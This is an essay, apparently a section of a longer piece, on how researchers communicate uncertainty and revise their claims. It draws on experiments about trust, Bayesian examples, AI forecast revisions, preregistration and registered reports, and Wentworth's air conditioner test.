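Authors may avoid admitting doubt because they expect readers to trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether readers do in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), which reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India, or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then answered questions on rating scales, with these average results.

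| Rating | Estimate only | With a range | With a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

Giving a range made people see the number as less certain but barely affected their trust in it, while a sentence saying the number could be higher or lower reduced trust by a full point. In later experiments, the sentence still lowered trust in the number but no longer significantly lowered trust in the source. Whether it said "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower made little difference. Adding only "estimated" or "around" had no detectable effect, so readers seem not to notice the hedges that writers use most. On the BBC site, 1,531 readers rated an unemployment rate of 3.9% as a little less certain when the article gave a range of 3.7% to 4.1%, but trusted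 it just as much.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, which used COVID-19 statistics and had 10,519 participants. Giving a range may have made the number seem slightly less trustworthy, but it didn't affect trust in the source.

Two reviews of the wider research also found small effects or none. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect, and 23 of them showed no clear effect individually. Most of the studies used made-up situations without a real communicator. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) covered 43 articles. It found that admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility very slightly,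 by 0.09 standard deviations, whereas reporting that experts disagree lowered it by 0.12.

Averages like these could hide opposite effects. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme found that an expert blogger who admitted a study's flaws seemed less expert but more honest. An alignment researcher looking for a job might care more about seeming expert.

Experiments in which the first statement turns out to be wrong are more relevant to an author deciding whether to admit a mistake. Charlotte Dries and her colleagues had a health authority make a claim with or without admitting uncertainty, then showed participants new evidence that the claim was incorrect. People who had heard about the uncertainty lost less trust, according to Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024). A review article, *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, describes a similar result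 from Batteux and colleagues. When a COVID-19 vaccine proved less effective than a government representative had said, trust generally fell, but by less if the first message had conveyed uncertainty.

Fair-minded readers have good reason to react this way. Suppose they think Lind is equally likely to be well calibrated or overconfident. Of the claims each kind of author rates at 95%, let 5% fail for the calibrated one and 25% for the overconfident one. At 70%, let the shares be 30% and 50%. (The overconfident author's figures are invented.) If a 95% claim fails, the readers' probability that Lind is well calibrated falls from 0.5 to

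0.05 / (0.05 + 0.25) ≈ 0.17,

but if a 70% claim fails it falls only to

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50) ≈ 0.38.

If an author states lower confidence in a claim before anyone finds a flaw in it, she loses less when the flaw is found, so she has less reason to defend the claim after she stops believing it.

Another drawback of stating doubt is that fewer people may see the claim. In *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) used a language model to score more than two million Twitter messages about research findings for how uncertain they sounded. People shared the more uncertain messages less often, and an experiment with artificial messages gave the same result. If forum readers behave similarly, Lind's careful version would reach fewer of the strangers who might spot its flaw, but it would also mislead fewer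 people if nobody spotted it.

The journalist Ezra Klein worried about the reverse problem, that numbers make readers too trusting. In an interview quoted in the EA Forum post *communicate your epistemic status shifts*, he imagined a 60% confidence level on top of "5,000 words of super aggressive argumentation". Readers might become more careful, or they might decide that anyone so self-critical must be right. The experiments with ranges don't settle this, because the British unemployment range came from a statistical survey, while a researcher's 60% may come only from a feeling.

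### Whether the author revises more

All these experiments measured readers' reactions. A smaller loss of trust should make revising less damaging for authors, but it doesn't follow that authors who hedge will change their minds more readily.

Falk and Zimmermann's experiment with a bowl of peas gives some reason to doubt that stating uncertainty keeps an author free to revise. Participants stuck to the numbers they had written down at the expense of accuracy, but those numbers were estimates without ranges. A third group could have written an estimate with a range, such as "2,000, but anything from 1,000 to 4,000". If that group had moved closer to the average of 2,615 than people who wrote only "2,000", it would suggest that stating uncertainty makes a first answer easier to revise.

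Comparing real authors who hedge with those who don't would be less informative. In McDiarmid and colleagues' study, psychologists who scored higher on intellectual humility updated their beliefs slightly more, and humble people probably also hedge more. Authors who hedge might therefore revise more even if hedging itself has no effect.

*communicate your epistemic status shifts* proposes that people report how their confidence has changed, for example from 70% to 55% after reading a comment. This shows how much weight they gave the comment and makes a small change of mind look normal. Without numbers, Lind mostly has to choose between defending her proposal and abandoning it. But small updates can also let her appear open-minded while avoiding a larger one. If each of four sound objections ought to halve the odds that her method works, her confidence should fall from 70% to about 13%. If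 she instead subtracted five points for each, she would end at 50%.

### Two forecasts that moved

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts of when very powerful AI will arrive are an example of an author revising published probabilities. In 2020 Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, posted a draft report that estimated how much computing power it would take to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She put the chance of its arrival by 2036 at about 15%, with a median of about 2050. In 2022 she raised the chance by 2036 to about 35% and moved the median to about 2040.

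Anyone can see the size of that change because she gave medians, whereas a move from "this century, quite possibly" to "sooner than I thought" would have hidden it. But part of the change came from picturing a somewhat lower and more specific bar for what counts as transformative, so a reader who compares only the two medians would wrongly attribute all of it to a change of mind about the speed of progress.

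*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, has a year in its title. Its authors' median forecasts were already somewhat later than that. In June 2025 a pseudonymous critic, titotal, attacked the model behind the forecast. In one version of it, each doubling in the length of tasks that AI can complete took 10% less time than the doubling before. If the first takes *d* months, it and all the later ones together, however many there are, fit into

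*d* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10*d* months.

With a first doubling of five months, the curve reaches infinity after 50 months. Starting from much shorter tasks hardly delays that point, so the forecast depends far less on what AI can do today than readers might suppose. Lifland accepted some of titotal's criticisms and corrected parts of the model. In December 2025 the authors published a new model, which put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one.

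These authors, like Carlsmith with his estimate of catastrophe, revised their published figures within about two years, whereas fourteen years passed between Dai's first post on updateless decision theory and his public doubts about it. This difference doesn't show that publishing numbers made revision easier, because AI progress kept supplying new evidence about dates and nothing comparable happened in decision theory. People who publish probabilities may also be unusually willing to revise them.

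Giving numbers made the revisions easier to see. It may also have made them easier to carry out, since an author can move a date by ten years and keep the general approach that produced it, as Cotra largely did. Titotal's criticism was possible because AI 2027 published a model in enough detail for others to check how it behaved. A median alone would have given critics much less to examine. But the title can't be revised in small steps, and readers who remember only the title will still think the forecast is 2027.

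### Hedging until nothing can be wrong

Lind could avoid all these difficulties by writing that comparing models might, in some settings, help people find some mistakes. This is true whether the models share 2% of their mistakes or 60%, so she would never have to retract it, but nobody could help her improve it either. *Cached Selves* advises against making definite claims that would be embarrassing to withdraw, and an author who takes that advice too far will write claims as vague as this one.

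Vagueness can have the same effect, even when an author expresses no doubt. In March 2024 Ngo complained in *ricraz's Shortform* that shard theory wasn't really a theory or even a hypothesis. Its original post had said that shards are not full subagents, and that most are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is one. Ngo thought a more useful version would describe subagents that form out of simpler parts and become more goal-directed at higher levels. Evidence could count against that version because it makes a claim about how trained systems are organised. Turner later wished he had stated the theory as explicit propositions, which suggests that he saw a similar problem.

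With credences, the equivalent is to say 50% about everything. The *Brier score*, a standard measure of forecasting error, penalises this. It takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it isn't) and squares it, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. Someone who says 70%, and is right 70% of the time, averages

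0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

A forecaster who makes claims with 70% confidence does better than one who takes no position, even though three in ten of those claims turn out false. This works only if the claims are definite enough to score. For example, "I'm 70% sure that comparing models helps" is no easier to refute than "comparing models helps."

The EA Forum explainer also asks for more posts that "lean into their beliefs", if that is the author's real position. Arnold's solution was to argue firmly in the body and put the doubt in a separate field, but Klein mocked that combination, and readers may forget the field. A commenter on *communicate your epistemic status shifts* advised authors to name the assumption most likely to make their argument fail, say how confident they are in it, and say how people could find out more. Lind could write that her proposal depends on the two models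 making different mistakes, that she is 60% confident they do, and that a few thousand test questions would show whether she is right. This would admit a good deal of doubt while showing critics exactly where to start.

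## Committing in advance to a method instead of a conclusion

Lind can do more than say that a few thousand test questions would show whether she is right. Before looking at any data, she can promise to put 5,000 questions to both models and report how many of their mistakes they share. Whatever the result, even if the models share 60% of their mistakes, she will have nothing to take back, because she promised only to run the test and report what it showed.

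### Plans and registered reports

A *preregistration* is a dated record of the question, the method and the analysis, made before the results are known. Lind would write down which models and questions she will use, what counts as a shared mistake, when she will stop and what she will calculate. She would file this in a registry that keeps the original version. After the test, she would report the planned calculation first, even if another one looked better. She could analyse the data in other ways, but she would have to say which analyses she added later and where she departed from the plan.

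In a *registered report*, Lind submits her question and method to a journal before she has results. The reviewers criticise them while she can still change the test, which is when Achmiz wanted criticism to come. If the editor accepts the plan, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever she finds, as long as she follows the plan and her conclusions fit the results.

The wish to look consistent makes authors defend old answers, and it may now make Lind finish the test. But many plans also contain a prediction, and publishing a prediction commits the author to an answer as well as a method. Lind could leave her prediction out, or ask other people for theirs. She would then expect to have to justify her reasoning, but would not have taken a side. Tetlock and colleagues' participants did their most complex thinking under these conditions.

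### Why a prediction earns more belief

In the comments on Dai's 2019 post about forum participation, Rohin Shah and John Maxwell discussed why it matters whether a hypothesis comes before the data. Shah said that people who get the data first and then choose a hypothesis take the right two steps in the wrong order. That order is fine for finding ideas, but many hypotheses fit any given data, so the fit is weak evidence for the one they happened to choose.

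Maxwell was puzzled about why preregistration works. If he shows you the code for an experiment and you can tell which hypothesis it tests, you can also catch him if he swaps the hypothesis afterwards. If you can't tell, the results could support several hypotheses, and naming one beforehand doesn't change the results. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer whether the hypothesis is named before or after the results. Maxwell thought that preregistration works because hindsight distorts people's memory of what they believed, and a plan forces them to be honest about it.

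Shah answered with two researchers. Alice runs an experiment and then picks a hypothesis that fits, while Bob picks his first and the result turns out to fit it. To put invented figures on this, let there be 1,000 hypotheses and ten equally likely results, each of which fits 100 of them. One researcher in five has real insight and names the true hypothesis half the time. Otherwise people guess, and Alice guesses among the 100 that fit. The chance that her hypothesis is true is

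0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01) + 0.8 × 0.01 ≈ 0.11.

Bob's hypothesis has about a 10% chance of being true when he names it, but only a 19% chance of fitting the result. Once it does fit, the chance that it is true rises to

0.10 / 0.19 ≈ 0.53.

Alice's hypothesis was bound to fit, so readers can't learn from the fit whether she had any insight. Bob's could easily have failed. If nobody had any insight, the order would make no difference, and each would have a 1% chance of being right.

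Maxwell asked whether readers could then trust an excellent researcher who chose a hypothesis afterwards. Shah would give such a person only a little more attention, because being right about one question is only weak evidence of being right about the next. Maxwell also brought up relativity, since Einstein presumably had the same data as other physicists and found a simple hypothesis that explained it. Shah agreed that this didn't fit his account but considered it an exception. Much conceptual alignment work looks more like relativity, because it is an attempt to make sense of things everyone can already see.

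*Predictivism* is the philosophical view that predicting a result supports a hypothesis more than explaining it afterwards. Predictivists disagree about why, but Choi, in *Preregistration and Predictivism*, argues that all of them have reasons to support preregistration.

### What happens to preregistered studies

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology and a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The result was positive in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. They consider it plausible that registered reports are less affected by selective publication and false positives. Researchers might also choose the format for hypotheses they doubt, which would produce a gap even if the format changed nobody's behaviour. O’Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered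 Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, set out to compare more closely matched papers because there was still relatively little evidence that the format works as intended.

Researchers who test other people's claims with a method fixed in advance also get fewer positive results. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested 274 positive claims after colleagues had reviewed each plan. It found a significant result in the original direction for 151 of them (55%), although most of the new studies were large enough to be nearly certain to detect an effect of the size first reported.

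Preregistration seems to have less effect when no journal has promised to publish the result. Another team matched 193 preregistered psychology studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered. On average, 69% of a preregistered study's results were positive, compared with 68% for the others. The preregistered studies did seem better planned: 55% included a calculation of how many participants were needed, compared with 23% of the others, and the median sample was 216 participants instead of 116. This comparison and the earlier one counted results differently, but together they suggest that removing the reward for a positive result matters more than filing a plan.

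A plan also restrains an author only if somebody compares it with the paper. Aline Claesen and her colleagues made this comparison for 27 preregistered studies in the journal *Psychological Science*. Two matched their plans completely. Of the other 25, only one disclosed every departure, and nine disclosed none.

Departing from a plan can be sensible. The team with the 193 pairs dropped one type of hypothesis from its main comparison after realising that its counting method treated the two groups differently. The team disclosed the change and reported the original calculation, which gave practically the same result.

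The most embarrassing case concerns preregistration itself. In 2023 Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that 16 newly discovered effects had replicated at a high rate, and credited practices such as large samples and preregistration. The Center for Open Science, whose executive director had co-written the paper, welcomed it in *the reforms are working*. But Bak-Coleman and Devezer, in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, pointed out that the project had originally set out to test whether effects shrink merely because scientists investigate them. Protzko and colleagues claimed that their replicability analyses were preregistered, but they were not. Jessica Hullman (2023), in *of course its preregistered just give me a sec*, highlighted another of Bak-Coleman and Devezer's criticisms, that the paper's measure of replicability differed from earlier ones in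 three ways.

The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months. Its notice cites, among other things, "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". Hullman, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for the investigation, writes in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024) that she looked for the preregistrations the authors also claimed for their pilot studies and found only a handful. The public record let outsiders discover the problem, but it hadn't stopped the authors from making the claim.

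Experiments on AI systems give researchers even more room to choose, because running another version takes little time and money. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that trying many versions can become routine and largely invisible. If there is no real effect, and each of 20 versions independently has a 5% chance of appearing to show one, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Machine-learning researchers already keep test data separate from training data, but this doesn't show readers how many prompts a researcher tried before reporting one.

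### The air conditioner test

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth preregistered an experiment to help settle an argument about air conditioners. He had started the argument with *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds I Learned From Air Conditioner Ratings*, which discussed a portable air conditioner with one hose and an average rating of 4.7 stars out of 5. The machine blows indoor air out of the window, so warm air comes in from outside to replace it. A second hose would let the machine draw in and expel outdoor air instead. Wentworth took the high rating as a sign that people often miss serious problems, which then never get fixed. He expected the same to happen with AI.

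Paul Christiano thought the problem was much smaller. He estimated that a machine with one hose wastes a fraction

(outside temperature − inside temperature) / (exhaust temperature − inside temperature)

of its cooling. The top of the fraction is the heat that each unit of incoming air brings back, and the bottom is the heat that each unit of exhaust removes. He put the loss at 25–30%, and cited official efficiency ratings and a product test by the review site Wirecutter. Both turned out to have weaknesses. Wirecutter had measured temperatures only within six feet of the machine, and 80% of the official rating came from conditions in which it was just 3°F warmer outside than inside.

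In *Preregistration*, Wentworth (2022) planned to add a second hose, made of cardboard, to his air conditioner and test it in a bedroom with and without that hose on a day when it was at least 80°F outside. Once the temperature settled, he would average readings from nine points in the room and subtract the average from the outside temperature. He was about 90% confident that this difference would be at least 50% larger with two hoses, and his median guess was that it would double. Christiano's estimate that using one hose loses 25–30% of the cooling implies that two hoses should cool 33–43% more (1/0.75 ≈ 1.33 and 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43), which is just below Wentworth's 50% cutoff.

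Posting the plan allowed some mistakes to be corrected before the test began. Wentworth had given Christiano's prediction as about 20% and suspected that Christiano's formula rested on an error. Christiano corrected the figure and explained the formula, which Wentworth came to think was probably a good model.

The comments under *Preregistration* also included objections to the test, such as that the cardboard hose might leak or restrict the airflow. One reader asked for a fixed rule for when the temperature had settled, and Wentworth said he would stop once it changed by less than his measurement error over 15 minutes. The same reader thought Wentworth should measure efficiency, since both setups might reach the same temperature using different amounts of electricity. Somebody else asked where the replacement air would come from and how warm it would be, which turned out to be close to the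 real weakness.

Another reader doubted that the result should decide anyone's views on AI. Wentworth replied that losing wouldn't overturn his views but would make him much less certain of them.

In *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, posted that June, Wentworth began by admitting that his main prediction was wrong. On the low fan setting, the bedroom was 20.6°F cooler than outside with one hose and 22.7°F cooler with two. On the high setting, the differences were 18.7°F and 22.2°F. On both settings, the second hose helped less than either man had predicted. Wentworth also did a run with the machine off, which wasn't in the plan, and the bedroom was still 13.1°F cooler than outside. He thought the neighbouring rooms were probably keeping it cool. The planned measure therefore included a lot of cooling that didn't come from the machine.

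| Measure of cooling | Gain from second hose, low fan | Gain from second hose, high fan |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between outside and inside, as planned | 10% | 19% |
| The same gap, minus the gap with the machine off | 28% | 63% |
| Fall in indoor temperature compared with the machine off | Not given | 96% |

Wentworth preferred the last measure, which agreed with his guess that the second hose would double the cooling. A reader pointed out that it had been cooler outside during the run with the machine off, and that correcting for this gave roughly the result in the second row. Wentworth agreed that the criticism was valid. Another commenter said that a building takes about a day to adjust to a change in temperature, so each run should have lasted longer than that. Wentworth's runs were much shorter. Their length had depended mostly on his meetings and on when temperatures seemed to stop changing,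 a looser standard than the rule he had agreed to.

Wentworth wrote that he had "basically thrown out" his preregistration and thought this was the right choice. He also made a mental note to check whether he was avoiding a conclusion he disliked. He still believed that buyers who understood the problem would pay $20 for a second hose. One critic, who had designed consumer products, was annoyed that Wentworth, after admitting the effect was smaller than expected, had chosen an analysis that let him defend his original point.

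The measurements barely changed Christiano's estimate either. When he rechecked his reasoning, he found two errors that had happened to cancel out, one of which a reader had exposed. He then realised that he had underestimated the effect of humidity, and raised his estimate of the loss to 35–40%. By the same conversion as before, two hoses would cool about 54–67% more, above Wentworth's cutoff. Christiano expected that his reasoning about AI was wrong in many similar ways.

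Wentworth may well have been right to drop the planned measure, because the run with the machine off showed a real fault in it. But he might not have looked so hard for a fault if the gap had doubled as he expected. Preregistering let readers see that he had switched measures and how much this changed the answer, though it didn't stop him from switching. A trial run before he filed the plan would probably have revealed the fault while he had no result to explain away.

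### What a conceptual author can fix in advance

Purely conceptual work has no data to collect, but an author can still say beforehand what would count as success and when they would give up. Early in 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, offered prizes of up to $50,000 for ways of eliciting latent knowledge. Its researchers had already explained how they judged ideas. One person proposes a way of training an AI system to report what it knows, and another looks for a *counterexample*, a plausible outcome of the training in which the system still gives false answers. Entrants could therefore look for counterexamples to their own proposals before submitting them. The center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000.

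These criteria committed the center to a way of judging proposals, including ones unlike its own. But its researchers still decided which counterexamples were plausible. An entrant who thought a method needed to work only in likely cases, not in every plausible one, would have lost under the rules however good the argument was.

Authors can also name a condition for abandoning an approach, as Lind did when she promised to drop hers if the models shared more than a fifth of their mistakes. The condition has to allow for bad luck. If the true share is 15% and she examines only 20 mistakes, there is about a 17% chance that five or more will be shared and she will drop a method she should have kept. With 400 mistakes, the chance of wrongly dropping it is well under 1%.

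Some agendas, like Dai's work on updateless decision theory, neither succeed nor clearly fail, so no single event prompts the author to reconsider. A review date would give the author a set time to do so. Wentworth's roughly yearly posts called "The Plan" serve a similar purpose.

As an illustration, Lind might begin an invented agenda on choosing pairs of models with this commitment:

> I want to know whether what companies publish about how they train their models is enough to choose pairs of models that rarely make the same mistake. I'm not predicting the answer. By 1 March I'll post a rule for choosing pairs, and then test it on 5,000 questions I haven't used before. A mistake is shared if both models give the same wrong answer. I'll drop the rule if the pairs it chooses share more than a fifth of their mistakes, or if two of the three reviewers named below think it would fail for models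 that deceive us on purpose. Otherwise I'll review the agenda on 1 September and post my decision, even if nothing has changed. I may revise this plan before I see any results, but I'll leave the old wording up.

The second condition relies on other people's judgement because Lind has no test for it. The reviewers could be wrong and lead her to give up a good idea. But she would no longer be the only judge of whether an objection had defeated her idea.

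### When the method becomes the position

An author can get attached to a method too. Lind would have told everyone that counting shared mistakes on test questions is the right way to judge her idea. If a critic then objects that these questions are nothing like the work future systems will do, she has the same reasons to resist as before. The damage could be greater, because a bad method can produce many wrong answers, and each new result gives her more to defend.

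The retracted paper may be an example. Its authors included prominent advocates of preregistration, and they shared it widely as a victory for reform. Hullman had thought such reforms were doing some good, but the episode made her doubt it. She still tells researchers to preregister if they find it useful, but not to expect a few simple rituals to produce solid science. Gelman (2014) had warned that preregistration won't fix a bad study. We can't tell from the outside whether attachment to the method played a part, or whether 17 authors lost track of their plans during a six-year project.

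Defenders of preregistration reply that it doesn't stop anyone from exploring, since authors can still run any unplanned analysis if they label it as exploratory. This addresses the worry that plans prevent discoveries, but it doesn't help when an author won't abandon a plan they ought to abandon.

A more useful reply is that a commitment to a method can end. A preregistration covers one study, so once Lind has reported the result, she can use a different method in her next study without breaking her commitment. A promise to pursue a whole research agenda has no natural end, so a review date is more important for it.

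Methods are also easier to test than many claims about future AI. Lind could make up sets of answers in which she knows how many mistakes are shared, and check whether her procedure finds that number. If it doesn't, she can replace it before it has produced any results for her to defend.

She could also design the test with a critic and agree beforehand on what each of them would conclude from each possible result. Wentworth and Christiano did not go that far. Christiano had said before the test that its outcome would have only limited relevance to whether the original post was overstated, so when both predictions failed, both men could reasonably keep most of their earlier beliefs.
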